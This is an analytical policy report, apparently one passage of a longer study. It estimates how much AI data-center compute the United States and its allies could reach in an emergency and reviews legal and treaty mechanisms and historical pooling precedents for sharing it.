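GSFM's *AI Data Center Compute Capacity, U.S. Versus The Rest Of The World* (2026), dated July 24, gives the United States a much higher share of global AI compute capacity, 93 percent. Financial Investigator's *The US leads the way in AI data centre capacity* has the same text, credited to the asset manager Payden & Rygel. Neither version cites a source or explains a method.

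The 93 percent figure can't be right as a share of all AI compute. If the United States never received more than 78 percent of new AI compute in any period since 2022, it can't have accumulated 93 percent of the total. China and Europe also have about 10 and 5 percent, which together exceed the 7 percent that the claim leaves for the rest of the world.

The most likely explanation is that someone added up the compute at known large sites and treated the sum as the world total. In September 2026, for example, the site-by-site database in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered an estimated 44 percent of global AI compute. Giant American campuses are among the easiest sites to find. If 93 percent of the compute on such a list were American, that would show only that the United States had at least 41 percent of the world total (0.93 × 44).

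Richardson and colleagues also report a figure of 93 percent, which readers could confuse with this one. It is the share, by value, of AI projects *outside* the United States in which American companies had any role, including supplying hardware.

### Who runs the data centers outside the United States

The study by Richardson and colleagues remains the main source on foreign operators. They asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects", then checked the details by hand in news articles, government announcements and industry reports. They found 775 projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion in total, though some were only planned.

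| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment value | Share of value, AI projects only |
|---|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Host country's own company | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies ran fewer than one project in five, but theirs were much larger than average. Chip counts were not public for most projects, so the researchers used investment as a proxy for compute. This is better than counting projects, which would treat a $5 billion campus and a $20 million server hall as equal. But investment also covers land, buildings and ordinary servers, and costs differ between countries.

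The data are also old. Collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of the compute that existed at the end of 2025 was added after collection ended. The data include planned projects and so may cover some of that compute, but how much is unknown.

It is hard to tell whether 48 percent is too high or too low. Some of the unidentified operators are probably American, which would raise the figure, but Richardson and colleagues warn that Chinese projects are underreported, and counting those would lower it.

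### The sum for 100 units

Suppose the world's AI compute is 100 units. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so one unit is 200,000, or twice what the patching example needs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone owned around 5 million, or 25 units.

If 75 units are in the United States, 25 are abroad. US companies operate 48 percent of those, or 12 units. An order that reached all 12 would add 16 percent to the 75 at home.

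If only 54 units are in the United States, 46 are abroad and US companies operate about 22 of them. The same order would then add 41 percent. In general, if *h* is the share at home and *u* is the US-operated share of the rest, the addition is

*u* × (1 − *h*) / *h*

A lower home share raises the result twice over, because there is more compute abroad and less at home to compare it with.

| Units at home | Basis | Units abroad | US-operated abroad | Addition to domestic capacity |
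|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | Hyperscale data centers | 46 | 22.1 | 41% |
| 72 | AI compute since 2022 | 28 | 13.4 | 19% |
| 75 | Known AI clusters | 25 | 12.0 | 16% |
| 78 | If the whole stock matched deliveries in early 2026 | 22 | 10.6 | 14% |

The 41 percent is a reasonable estimate for general cloud capacity but a poor one for AI compute, because it starts from the location of all hyperscale data centers, not just those used for AI. Richardson and colleagues used the same starting point. They calculated that the United States may have a claim to jurisdiction over 76 percent of global compute (54 + 46 × 0.48), or up to 80 percent for AI data centers (54 + 46 × 0.56). The 80 percent figure combines an operator share for AI projects with a location share for all hyperscale sites. Starting from 75 domestic units instead of 54 would raise the total to 89, but only 14 would be abroad.

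### Unidentified operators and China

Projects with no known operator make up 36 percent of the investment value, so the US-operated share could in principle be anywhere from 48 to 84 percent.

| Share of the unidentified value that is US-operated | US-operated share abroad | Addition, 75 units at home | Addition, 54 units at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 16% | 41% |
| Half | 66% | 22% | 56% |
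| Three-quarters, as among identified operators | 75% | 25% | 64% |
| All | 84% | 28% | 72% |

Epoch AI's ownership data make the bottom row very unlikely when 75 units are in the United States. US companies would be running 96 units (75 in the United States and 21 abroad), leaving 4 for everyone else, but Chinese companies alone own just over 5. This assumes that US companies run everything in the United States and that owners mostly run their own chips. Neither assumption is exactly true, but the exceptions would have to be large to make the row plausible.

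A bigger problem is that much of the compute outside the United States is in China, where a US order has almost no chance of working. By Epoch AI's trade figures, China has about 10 of the 28 units abroad, or more than a third. In the study of foreign projects, Chinese companies' sites inside China account for only about 4 percent of the value. Applying the 48 percent to all 28 units therefore counts some compute in China as run by American companies when it isn't.

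Leaving China out on both sides corrects for this:

1. Of 100 units, 72 are in the United States and 10 in China, so 18 are elsewhere.
2. Without those Chinese sites, US companies operate about half of the foreign investment value (48 / 96).
3. Half of 18 is 9 units, which would add 12.5 percent to the 72 at home.

If US companies also ran every unidentified project, the addition would be almost 16 units, or 22 percent, instead of 9 units. The lower figure fits the ownership data better. It would mean that US companies run 81 units, 10 more than the five largest own. Other American companies, such as xAI and the cloud company CoreWeave, could plausibly own those 10.

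Nine units is still a large amount of compute, about 1.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. But it is nominal compute, and some of the American companies that operate it, such as Equinix, couldn't reassign their customers' chips.

### What is left after the host governments decide

A host government can stop work at a site within hours, so a US order could reach only as much of the 9 units as the hosts allow. No data exist on how often hosts would agree to such a request, so the percentages in the next table are assumptions. They are shares of capacity, not of the number of countries. The table also assumes that companies cooperate once the host has agreed, although it is doubtful whether the Defense Production Act covers machines abroad.

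| Scenario | Capacity whose hosts agree | Units reached abroad | Addition to domestic capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts face the same attack and want the patches | 80% | 7.2 | 10% |
| Some hosts agree in time, others keep their chips or argue over terms | 50% | 4.5 | 6% |
| The United States is fighting a war that most hosts want to stay out of | 20% | 1.8 | 2.5% |

If US companies also ran all the unidentified projects, the additions would be about 17.5, 11 and 4 percent. A planner who wanted a single figure could use 6 percent, but it depends on a guess about politics and on operator data that were already two years old in 2026.

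Other losses affect American and foreign sites alike, so they leave these percentages unchanged. For example, operators might be able to clear only a tenth of their machines within 72 hours, whether in Virginia or Dublin. Some chips in the total aren't running yet, because Epoch AI mostly counts a chip when its maker records the sale, and installation can take weeks or months. With the stock tripling every year, a two-month delay would mean about a sixth of it was not yet running.

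The patching example needs 100,000 H100-equivalents, far less than any of these totals. The 72 units at home come to 14.4 million, so the example would use about 0.7 percent of domestic capacity. If operators cleared a tenth of their machines, they would free 1.44 million H100-equivalents in the United States and, in the middle scenario, 90,000 abroad. The US government would need foreign sites mainly if the attack had shut down a large part of the American grid, or if the work needed over a million H100-equivalents. It might also prefer foreign sites if they had idle machines and the American sites didn't, since using them would avoid disrupting customers at home.

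### Counting the three invented sites

The sites in Dublin, Norway and Abu Dhabi show how much depends on the method of counting. Suppose each could free 100,000 H100-equivalents.

| Method of counting | Dublin | Norway | Abu Dhabi | Counted as American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By location | No | No | No | 0 |
| By owner | Yes | No | No | 100,000 |
| By operator | Yes | No | Yes | 200,000 |
| By tenant | Mostly no | Yes | Partly | Somewhat over 100,000 |

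The 9 units come from a count by operator, so they leave out sites like the Norwegian one, where an American AI company rents machines from a European operator. The estimate is therefore too low, but by an unknown amount, because rental contracts are often secret. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* notes that the location of a cluster in its data doesn't determine who uses it, since many clusters are available through the cloud.

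The host of a single site either agrees or refuses, so the averages in the scenarios become whole sites that are available or not. In the friendliest case, all three governments agree and 300,000 H100-equivalents are available. If the attack has also reached Emirati banks and the UAE keeps its chips, 200,000 remain. In a disputed war, Ireland might refuse because of its neutrality and the UAE because it fears more strikes, leaving only the 100,000 in Norway. The operator count would have left out the Norwegian site and put the American total at zero.

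Any one of the sites would be enough for the patching work. If each of the three hosts had an even chance of agreeing and decided independently, the chance that at least one agreed would be 87.5 percent (1 − 0.5³), compared with 50 percent for Dublin alone. The real chance would be lower, because a war that worried Ireland would probably worry the Emirates too. Asking several hosts in advance would still improve the chance of getting access more than finding a larger site in one country.

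### Allies have more of their compute abroad

Most of the compute that US companies run is in the United States, so the argument for reaching compute in other countries is weaker than it would be if much of every country's compute were abroad. In the corrected estimate, US companies run 81 units, 9 of them (11 percent) abroad. Starting from 75 units at home and 12 abroad gives 14 percent. Even Synergy's broader count gives only 29 percent (22 out of 76).

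China relies more on foreign sites. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October 2026 that remote access to data centers abroad would supply about 24 percent of China's computing capacity by the end of the year and 31 percent by the end of 2027. According to iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026), which reports the estimate, the think tank considers this capacity hard to measure because cloud companies rarely identify their customers.

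European countries probably rely even more on foreign sites, though nobody seems to have measured how much compute Europeans use. Europe 2031 estimates that Europe hosts about 5 percent of the world's AI compute, mostly in the Nordic countries, and has about a quarter of the world's economy. If Europeans used compute in proportion to their economy, they would use 25 percent of the world's AI compute, and at least 80 percent of what they used would be outside Europe. If they used only 10 percent of the world's AI compute, at least half of what they used would be outside Europe.

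Compute hosted in Europe would be scarce in an emergency. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together appear to have less computing power than the Amazon-Anthropic site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Epoch AI now lists at 818,000 H100-equivalents. A European request for 100,000 H100-equivalents would then take more than 12 percent of the European sites' total, and several governments would have to agree on whose customers to displace.

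Phillips-Robins and colleagues found no major publicly known concentration of AI chips operating in Australia, Italy or South Korea. Australia's population is about 8 percent of the American one, so a proportional need would be about 8,000 H100-equivalents. At the Abilene site's ratio of power to chips, those would draw about 6.5 megawatts. An ordinary cloud data center could contain that many chips without appearing on a list of major AI sites, so Australia may have enough at home. But if an American company runs them, the Australian government would still depend on engineers in the United States to reassign them.

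If there weren't enough chips in Australia, its government would have little compute abroad to command. Companies that were neither American nor Chinese ran 12 percent of the projects in Richardson and colleagues' data outside their own countries, but those projects made up almost none of the value. Australia therefore probably has no company like Microsoft, with large foreign sites that the government could try to reach through headquarters. The government could ask Australian companies to give up machines they rent in the United States, but an American priority order could then displace the Australian work, because Australia would be one more customer.

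### Malaysia as a host

Malaysia is in the opposite position, hosting more and more compute that belongs to others. iG reports that Amazon and Oracle have invested $6 billion each there, and Microsoft and Google $2 billion each. In early November 2026, Google's parent company Alphabet announced another $15 billion. These American investments total $31 billion, about what the first gigawatt of Stargate UAE costs. If all of it went into AI capacity at a similar price, it would pay for roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

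That is an upper limit, and the real figure could be much lower. Some of the money will buy ordinary servers, and Alphabet will take years to spend its portion. Richardson and colleagues found reports of delays, cancellations or other serious setbacks at 30 percent of Malaysian projects and 27 percent of Irish ones, compared with 12 percent across all countries. If a quarter of the $31 billion ended up as working AI capacity, it would provide about 300,000 H100-equivalents, three times the amount needed in the patching example.

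Chinese companies also use part of the region's capacity. Alibaba runs six data centers in Malaysia, and the Institute for Progress estimates that three-quarters of the foreign data centers from which China rents compute are in Southeast Asia. If China's 10 units at home are 76 percent of its total, it rents about 3 more abroad, and perhaps 2.4 of those, or about 470,000 H100-equivalents, are in Southeast Asia. This estimate is rough because it combines two organizations' estimates and assumes that the rented data centers are of similar size.

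Chinese companies rent this capacity legally, as iG notes. The export rule of November 2026 requires the data centers to have a US license to supply large amounts of it, so Washington might want to displace these customers first. But Malaysia's government expects the industry to create many new jobs, and an American order to evict Chinese customers would threaten part of the business that pays for those jobs. If Malaysia needed the chips for its own hospitals and banks, it would still have to persuade an American or Chinese operator to start running their programs.

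## Existing agreements that could let allies share compute

Allied governments already have agreements for getting scarce goods from one another's companies in a crisis, and some also cover services. Nobody wrote them with AI data centers in mind. Whether one would help a government find 100,000 H100-equivalents in 72 hours often depends on a single definition and on whether the company that gets the request is allowed to refuse.

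### Security-of-supply arrangements

The United States has security-of-supply arrangements with 18 countries, according to a list from the Department of War. The department can ask companies in those countries to fill its orders first, and the partner governments can ask the same of American companies. Norway, Sweden and Finland are on the list, but Ireland and the United Arab Emirates aren't.

The arrangements cover defense goods and services, so an order for cloud capacity could qualify. In the invented Norwegian case, the Pentagon could use one to approach the European operator, which it has no power to command:

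1. A Pentagon office orders capacity, and the operator replies that it is fully booked.
2. The office asks the Pentagon's priorities team for help.
3. The team contacts the Norwegian defense ministry.
4. The ministry asks the operator to serve the Pentagon first.

The operator can still refuse. Seven of the 18 partners have a code of conduct that their companies can choose to join. When Estonia signed its arrangement, the Department of Defense said that Estonian firms would "voluntarily agree to make every reasonable effort" to give the United States priority. A data center operator could reply that evicting hundreds of customers goes beyond a reasonable effort. If a company hasn't joined its country's code, the ministry can ask it to join or to help without joining.

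The arrangements don't bind the governments either, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security of Supply Arrangements (SOSAs)* (2021). The report warns that a company in a partner country could get preferred access to American suppliers and later fail to fill an American request. It suggests that Congress could have an arrangement suspended after a refusal. Suspension might deter some companies from refusing, but it wouldn't provide any chips during the emergency.

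The arrangements also support only the Pentagon's own contracts and subcontracts. If a civilian agency were running the patching work, the Pentagon would have to buy the capacity for that agency. The US rules set no deadline for any step, so a request might take an afternoon or several weeks.

The Atlantic Council (2021), a Washington think tank, counted 28 countries that had supply agreements with the United States, which differed widely in scope and enforceability. It found little evidence of whether partners would honor the security-of-supply arrangements in a military crisis, because there were few recent cases and the texts themselves offered little guidance.

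Switzerland had no such arrangement, and in 2003 a Swiss company held up deliveries of a small part for American guided bombs while Switzerland was restricting arms exports to countries fighting in Iraq. A request from one defense ministry to another would probably not have changed that, and it might not change Ireland's neutrality policy either.

### What allies can request in the United States

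The arrangements are formally reciprocal, but an ally can get more from them than the Pentagon can. American priority ratings have no legal authority outside the United States, according to eCFR's *Special Priorities Assistance*. However, if Norway needs something from an American company for defense, the Pentagon can endorse the request and the Commerce Department can authorize a rating, which the company must then honor.

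Under section 700.58 of the same rules, a person in any foreign country, including one without an arrangement, can apply for a rating to protect or restore critical infrastructure. The DPA's definition of national defense includes "critical infrastructure assistance to any foreign nation", and Part 700 defines an "item" to include a service. Ireland could therefore ask for a rated order for cloud capacity in Virginia to patch its hospitals' software.

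| Who wants the capacity | Where the machines are | Where the request goes | Must the company obey? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon | Norway | Norwegian defense ministry | No |
| The Pentagon | Canada | Canadian procurement department | No |
| Norway, for defense | United States | The Pentagon, then Commerce | Yes, if Commerce grants a rating |
| Canada, for defense | United States | Canadian procurement department | Yes, once the order has a rating |
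| Ireland, for critical infrastructure | United States | The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and Commerce | Yes, if Commerce grants a rating |

The foreign-assistance rules are the clearest way for an ally to get a binding claim on AI compute under existing law. US officials have used them for military equipment, though no public case involves computing.

The ally would still need American officials to decide that its program promotes US national defense, and they could refuse. If the same attack had hit both countries, American agencies would be placing orders for the same machines, and the Commerce Department would have to decide whose work came first. The power to grant ratings would also lapse if Title I expired.

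Canada deals with the Commerce Department under a 1998 memorandum that, according to the Congressional Research Service, works like a security-of-supply arrangement. Like a Norwegian data center, a Canadian one may refuse an American request. But a Canadian buyer of defense goods can apply to its own government's procurement department for authority to place rated orders in the United States, whereas a Norwegian buyer has to go through the Pentagon. When only three days are available, having one fewer office to persuade could make a difference.

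### Which countries count as a domestic source

Canada also has a special place in the text of the DPA. The U.S. Congress defined a "domestic source" as a company that meets two conditions when it has a US government contract for critical components or critical technology items:

- It does substantially all of the work in the United States or Canada.
- It buys substantially all of the components it needs from other companies that do so.

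This definition matters mainly for deciding whom the U.S. government can fund or buy from. The priority power in section 101 doesn't depend on it, so a Canadian company running a data center in Montreal could be a domestic source and still be free to turn down a U.S. government order.

It is also doubtful that an AI data center would qualify. A critical technology item has to be a material, so cloud capacity would qualify only if government lawyers treated it as a service ancillary to the chips. If the contract required the operator to buy new chips, most would come from Taiwan.

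The definition is broader for Title III, the DPA's funding title. Congress added Australia and the United Kingdom there, with restrictions:

- American and Canadian companies must be unable to meet the need fully.
- The purpose must be to develop or produce defense articles or critical materials, and a cloud service is unlikely to be either.
- The administration must report to Congress at least 30 days before it acts.

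A 30-day notice rules out any new deal during a ten-day emergency. A deal with a Canadian company is more feasible, because the Pentagon can pay Canadian companies without that notice, and in 2024 it used Title III money for two Canadian mining companies. The US government could perhaps pay a Canadian operator in advance to keep some capacity ready. The contract would then oblige the operator to provide that capacity, while the definition would only make it eligible for the money.

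### Emergency powers in the European Union

The European Union has newer emergency laws. Some of them can bind companies in all 27 member states, but the strongest powers are over goods.

| Instrument | Who has to comply | Does it cover AI compute? | Who starts it | Likely speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority requests under the Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act | Companies that accept a request | Probably not, since the requests are for goods | The Council, then the Commission | Days or weeks |
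| Priority orders under the Chips Act | Chip plants with a special EU status or certain subsidies | No, only chips and what goes into them | The Council, then the Commission | Months, because chips take that long to make |
| Emergency access to EuroHPC supercomputers | EuroHPC, for the EU's share of machine time | Yes | EuroHPC and the Commission | Possibly days |
| EU Cybersecurity Reserve | Security companies under contract | No, it supplies specialists | A government that needs help | Days |

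The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act has applied only since May 29, 2026, so there is little experience with it. In a crisis that disrupts trade within the EU, the Council, where national governments vote, can activate an emergency mode. The European Commission can then ask companies to put certain orders first. A company may decline, but if it accepts, it can be fined for failing to deliver. In return, it gets some protection against claims from the customers it displaces.

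The act's priority requests cover only "crisis-relevant goods", while its joint purchasing rules cover both goods and services. The Commission could therefore probably buy cloud capacity on behalf of several governments, but it couldn't use a priority request to move them ahead of other customers. It couldn't use one for chips either, because the act leaves semiconductors to the Chips Act of 2023.

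The EU's Chips Act lets the Commission require certain European chip plants to fill an order before all others during a semiconductor crisis. The plants accept this duty in return for a special status or public money. But a new order would take months to manufacture, and no European plant makes Nvidia's AI chips. The EU did not activate the crisis powers even when carmakers ran short of Nexperia's chips in 2025.

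EuroHPC, a joint body of the EU and participating countries, buys supercomputers and gives researchers time on them. It can grant part of that time for urgent work without the usual competition. EuroHPC is the only one of the four instruments that provides compute itself, but the amount is small. JUPITER, its largest machine, is in Germany and has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, each roughly equal to an H100. The EU paid about half the cost and controls a similar share of the time, so it could offer around 12,000 H100-equivalents, or 12 percent of what the patching example needs.

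That could still be valuable to a small country, which might need only a few thousand chips to check the software its hospitals and power companies use. EuroHPC mainly serves civilian research by European users, so a European agency would find it easier to get access than the Pentagon would.

The EU also wants AI "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that the Commission received 76 expressions of interest in June 2025, but that construction hadn't begun a year later. The Commission could still copy the bargain in the Chips Act and require a gigafactory that takes public money to accept priority orders for computing time in an emergency.

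Lawmakers could do something similar for private data centers through the Cloud and AI Development Act, which the Commission announced in April 2025. Its main aim then was to at least triple the EU's data center capacity within five to seven years. More capacity would help in an emergency, but a government would still need a legal right to use it.

The EU's Cybersecurity Reserve shows how a claim on computing capacity could work without compulsion. Under the Cyber Solidarity Act of 2025, the EU pays security companies in advance to be ready to send specialists when a member state suffers a serious attack. A future contract could also require the companies to provide an agreed amount of computing capacity, which the specialists would need if they were using AI models to find and repair flaws.

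### NATO's civil preparedness and cloud contracts

NATO members have agreed on seven baseline requirements for civil preparedness. Each member has to keep its government, energy, food and water supplies, transport and civil communications working in a crisis, and be able to handle mass casualties and large movements of people. NATO reviews each member's progress.

The requirement closest to computing covers civil communications, meaning phone and data networks. It could justify protecting a data center that a mobile network depends on, but it doesn't give Norway a right to use chips in the Netherlands. Members also can't activate the requirements, because these are standards they are supposed to meet all the time.

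NATO could still build on these requirements by adding computing capacity as an eighth, or by asking each member to report how much computing capacity it could free within 72 hours. In 2025 the allies agreed to spend 1.5 percent of GDP a year by 2035 on a broad category that includes protecting infrastructure and networks and preparing civilians for emergencies. A government could probably count the cost of reserving compute towards that target.

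NATO also buys cloud services itself. In November 2025, Google announced a contract to supply a NATO training and analysis center with an air-gapped cloud, which is suitable for secret work because it runs without a connection to the internet or to Google's other data centers. But an isolated system can't use machines elsewhere when demand suddenly rises, and the contract gives individual members no claim on Google's commercial capacity. An emergency contract would need to combine a small secure system with the ability to add ordinary machines for work that isn't secret.

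### What Pax Silica members have signed

Pax Silica is a US-led group of countries that want secure supply chains for AI. The State Department launched it in December 2025. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) says it aims to reduce dependence on China. The European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and Greece joined in June 2026. Membership later stood at 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*.

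The group's membership does not match the older defense agreements. It includes the UAE, which has no security-of-supply arrangement with the United States, but not Canada, which has the closest legal ties to American defense supply. Bean lists this inconsistency among the criticisms of the group, along with its lack of focus and of binding commitments.

The Pax Silica Declaration mentions compute as one of many areas for partnership. The nearest thing to a promise of access is that members "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. A member could cite this sentence when asking for help. But it only requires members to try, and the declaration sets no amount, deadline or emergency procedure. A government could also meet this commitment by letting its companies sell chips or cloud services as usual.

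On November 15, 2026, the United States also signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE and the United Kingdom. *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (News, 2026) reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign a week later.

The declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces in full, has no clause on sharing capacity. The signatories call the protection of sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure a "shared endeavor", and they are mainly concerned with theft, hostile control and disruption. Key4biz's Italian article *Pax Silica USA e “dichiarazione di San Francisco”* likewise describes a non-binding political agreement that does not allocate money or divide capacity among the signatories.

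The declaration has no legal force, but a host government might still quote it against an American order. The signatories repeat an earlier commitment to protect critical infrastructure from "undue access, influence, or control". They had China in mind, but an Emirati official could argue that an order from Washington to evict Emirati banks from a data center in Abu Dhabi is also undue control.

The signatories also plan working groups, and one of the five proposed topics is the security and resilience of "super intelligence". The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains* explains that the US government has used this term for AI since President Trump ordered the change. A working group on this topic would be a sensible place to negotiate emergency sharing. It could start by listing officials who can approve a request at night or on a weekend, which would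 be useful even if the members never agreed on how much compute to share.

Pax Silica's members can also agree on narrow projects. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) describes one called Pax Pass, a planned system to speed up shipments of AI equipment through Panama by approving them in advance and verifying the cargo. Governments could similarly approve defenders, operators and types of work before an emergency. Pax Pass covers only goods in transit, so it wouldn't help anyone use a chip that is already running.

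### The Carnegie proposal for a compute coalition

Phillips-Robins and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, make the most detailed public proposal for cooperation on compute. They argue that no democracy can build the world's AI infrastructure alone, and that democracies should pool their land, electricity, capital and industrial strengths.

The paper bases its case on a financial model of a 100-megawatt data center in each of ten countries, covering construction, chips, electricity, staff, taxes and revenue over twelve years. In the United States, such a data center would be worth about $10 billion over its life. A one-year delay would cost $543 million of that, more than the $441 million lost if electricity prices doubled. The paper concludes that governments should speed up permits and grid connections before spending on subsidies. It acknowledges that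 the model depends on contestable assumptions and mostly public data, so the trends are more reliable than the exact figures.

The proposal's international measures include faster approval for investment from allies, joint industrial policy for materials such as critical minerals, shared research on AI safety and security, and common standards for reporting incidents. These would help allies build data centers together and warn one another about attacks, but would not let one government use another's compute in a crisis.

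The coalition would have a narrower membership than Pax Silica because it is for democracies. It would exclude the UAE, which is at the top of the model's ranking with the United States, and would probably include Ireland and Norway.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend fast-track reviews for projects that meet conditions such as using clean energy or investing in the grid. A government could get emergency access cheaply by adding a condition that projects provide 5 percent of their capacity in an emergency, for at most ten days a year. The same condition might go into an export license.

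At the Abilene site's ratio, 100 megawatts would power about 120,000 H100-equivalents. Five percent of that would be 6,000, so about 17 such data centers would supply the 100,000 in the patching example. The data center in the model earns nearly $200 million a month at first. If the government used 5 percent of the capacity for ten days a year and paid nothing, the operator would lose about $3.3 million a year ($2.4 billion × 0.05 × 10/365), or $40 million over twelve years. A three-month delay would cost it $178 million. An operator in the United States should therefore accept the condition if doing so made approval three months faster.

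The calculation doesn't account for customers, who might pay less for machines they could lose. It also applies only to new data centers, which in most countries take two to three years to go from approval to operation, according to the Carnegie estimates.

### Formal commitments or ordinary cloud contracts

A government that wants computing capacity soon could rent it through a cloud contract, without a treaty. The contract can specify the number of chips, the notice period, the price and the security rules, and a court can enforce it. An agency that already has an account and approved software could start work within hours if machines were available.

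Governments take much longer to make agreements with one another or with whole industries. Even the American munitions agreements, which involved only one government, took nine months. An agreement on compute among ten governments would also have to settle who decides that an emergency has begun, whose customers lose access to their machines and who compensates them.

The cost of a contract depends on whether the government pays for capacity it isn't using. At the assumed $2 per H100-hour, 5,000 H100s would cost $2.4 million for ten days but almost $88 million for a year. Letting other customers use the machines on condition that they leave at short notice could recover much of the difference, and the government would pay mainly for the right to interrupt them.

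Several allies could also share one reservation. If five countries split the cost of 5,000 H100s kept ready all year, each would pay less than $18 million, and any one of them could use all 5,000 during an attack on its own networks. But pooling is poor protection against the kind of attack in the patching example, because a flaw in a common operating system would threaten all five countries at once, leaving each with 1,000.

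Contracts have a more serious weakness when governments compete for the same machines, because a cloud company can't sign away a government's powers. Suppose Norway rents 5,000 H100s in Virginia, and the US government then issues a priority order to the cloud company. The company has to serve the US government first, and the Defense Production Act (DPA) protects it if Norway sues for damages in an American court. If the machines are in Dublin instead, the Irish government can forbid the work despite the contract.

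The argument for an ordinary contract is stronger when a government needs only a few thousand chips, because an operator can usually find that many without displacing important customers. A formal commitment is easier to justify for 100,000 chips during an attack on many countries, since every government would be asking the same few companies for chips and someone with authority over those companies would have to decide who goes first.

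Norway, for example, could sign a cloud contract now and ask the U.S. Commerce Department to approve a priority rating for it before an emergency. Norway's order would then rank ahead of the cloud provider's ordinary customers, although an American order with a higher rating could still displace it. To prevent that, Washington would have to promise not to take back capacity that an ally was using for its own defense. It might do so in return for a similar promise from Norway about American work there.

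## How quickly allies have pooled scarce resources before

Governments have exchanged promises to share in an emergency before, for ships, oil and medical supplies. Most took weeks or months to deliver anything.

### Allied shipping in the First World War

In February 1917 Germany began sinking merchant ships around Britain and its allies without warning. British losses rose from an average of 24 ocean-going ships a month in 1916 to 80 a month in the first half of 1917 (Salter, 1921, *Allied Shipping Control*). By the end of 1917 Britain, France and Italy had 18 million tons of merchant shipping, down from 24.5 million before the war. They still had to import food and coal, and the United States needed ships to bring its army to France.

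Britain, France and Italy agreed on November 3, 1917, to share the burden of carrying food. A conference in Paris a few weeks later created the Allied Maritime Transport Council, with the United States taking part. The council first met on March 11, 1918, thirteen months after Germany's unrestricted submarine campaign began and eight months before the war ended.

Salter, a British official who was the council's secretary, gives several reasons why the Allies set it up only in the fourth year of the war. Until the winter of 1916–17 they had enough ships for essential imports and worried more about high freight prices. Each government also had to take control of its own ships and learn what it needed before it could compare its needs with the others'. An earlier committee, set up in January 1917, failed because its members were neither ministers who could decide policy nor the officials who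 assigned the ships.

The council gave direct orders to only about 500,000 tons of chartered neutral ships, less than 3 percent of the three European allies' tonnage. At the Paris conference, some delegates wanted an international board with full power over a common pool. The others refused to let a board that could outvote them control the ships that fed their people and armies. The council therefore consisted of ministers who agreed on a plan and then gave orders in their own countries, and each government managed and paid for its own ships. Specialist committees compared what each country needed in wheat, steel and other goods, and tried to cut every program to an equally strict standard.

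Once the right officials were working together, they could act quickly. In February 1918 Italy ran out of reserve coal. It needed at least 600,000 tons a month and had been importing about 440,000. Without waiting for the council's first meeting, British, French and Italian officials arranged for mines in southern France to send coal to Italy, partly by rail, while Britain promised to replace it with shipments to northern France. In the first full month, the Allies sent Italy 625,000 tons. Over eight months they came within 1 percent of the target, with no more strain on shipping than in 1917. France lost out because British supply problems and crowded French ports kept most of the replacement coal from arriving.

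The Allies' effort to feed occupied Belgium shows the risk of pooling resources without agreeing on each country's share. At the Paris conference, they jointly guaranteed ships to carry the food, but no government had to provide a set number. By April 1918 the relief effort was close to collapse. The council then took over, and Britain and the United States each supplied half of an emergency 100,000 tons of shipping. By November, deliveries were only about 7 percent below the plan.

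Salter had an interest in praising the council, but he admits that it never faced its hardest test, because only Britain had spare ships and could enforce any plan it thought reasonable by refusing to lend them. The United States would have similar power in a compute council, since it has about 72 percent of the world's AI compute.

In the Second World War, Britain and the United States set up another shipping board much faster, in January 1942, weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor. But the agencies that controlled the ships largely ignored it, and it was practically inactive by the spring of 1943.

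### The oil-sharing formula of 1974

After Arab producers cut off oil to several countries in 1973, a group of industrial countries founded the International Energy Agency (IEA). Members must hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of net oil imports and, in a major disruption, release stocks, restrain demand or share oil if necessary, according to the Australian Institute of Petroleum's *Oil Supply Emergencies and the IEA Response System*.

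The founding treaty contains a formula for sharing. It applies when the whole group, or a single member, loses at least 7 percent of its normal supply. In a group emergency the calculation works like this:

1. Every member cuts its consumption by 7 percent, or by 10 percent if the group has lost 12 percent or more.
2. If the group still doesn't have enough oil, members cover the gap from their reserves, in proportion to the reserves the treaty requires them to hold.
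3. A member's "supply right" is its reduced consumption minus what it has to take from its reserves.
4. Members with more current supply than their supply right pass the surplus to members with less.

Suppose two countries each normally use 100 units of oil a day. Country A produces 50 and imports 50, while Country B imports all 100, so B has to hold twice as much in reserve. An embargo then stops 20 units of A's imports, a tenth of the two countries' combined supply.

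| | Country A | Country B | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current supply after the embargo | 80 | 100 | 180 |
| Consumption after a 7 percent cut | 93 | 93 | 186 |
| Taken from reserves | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Supply right | 91 | 89 | 180 |
| Transfer | Receives 11 | Gives 11 | 0 |

Country B has lost no imports, yet it gives up 11 units a day and uses some of its reserves. To keep members from backing out at that point, the treaty makes sharing automatic unless a large majority votes to stop it. Even so, the procedure allows up to 8 days for committee meetings and the final vote, then another 15 days for governments to act. A compute request with a 72-hour deadline would expire before the vote.

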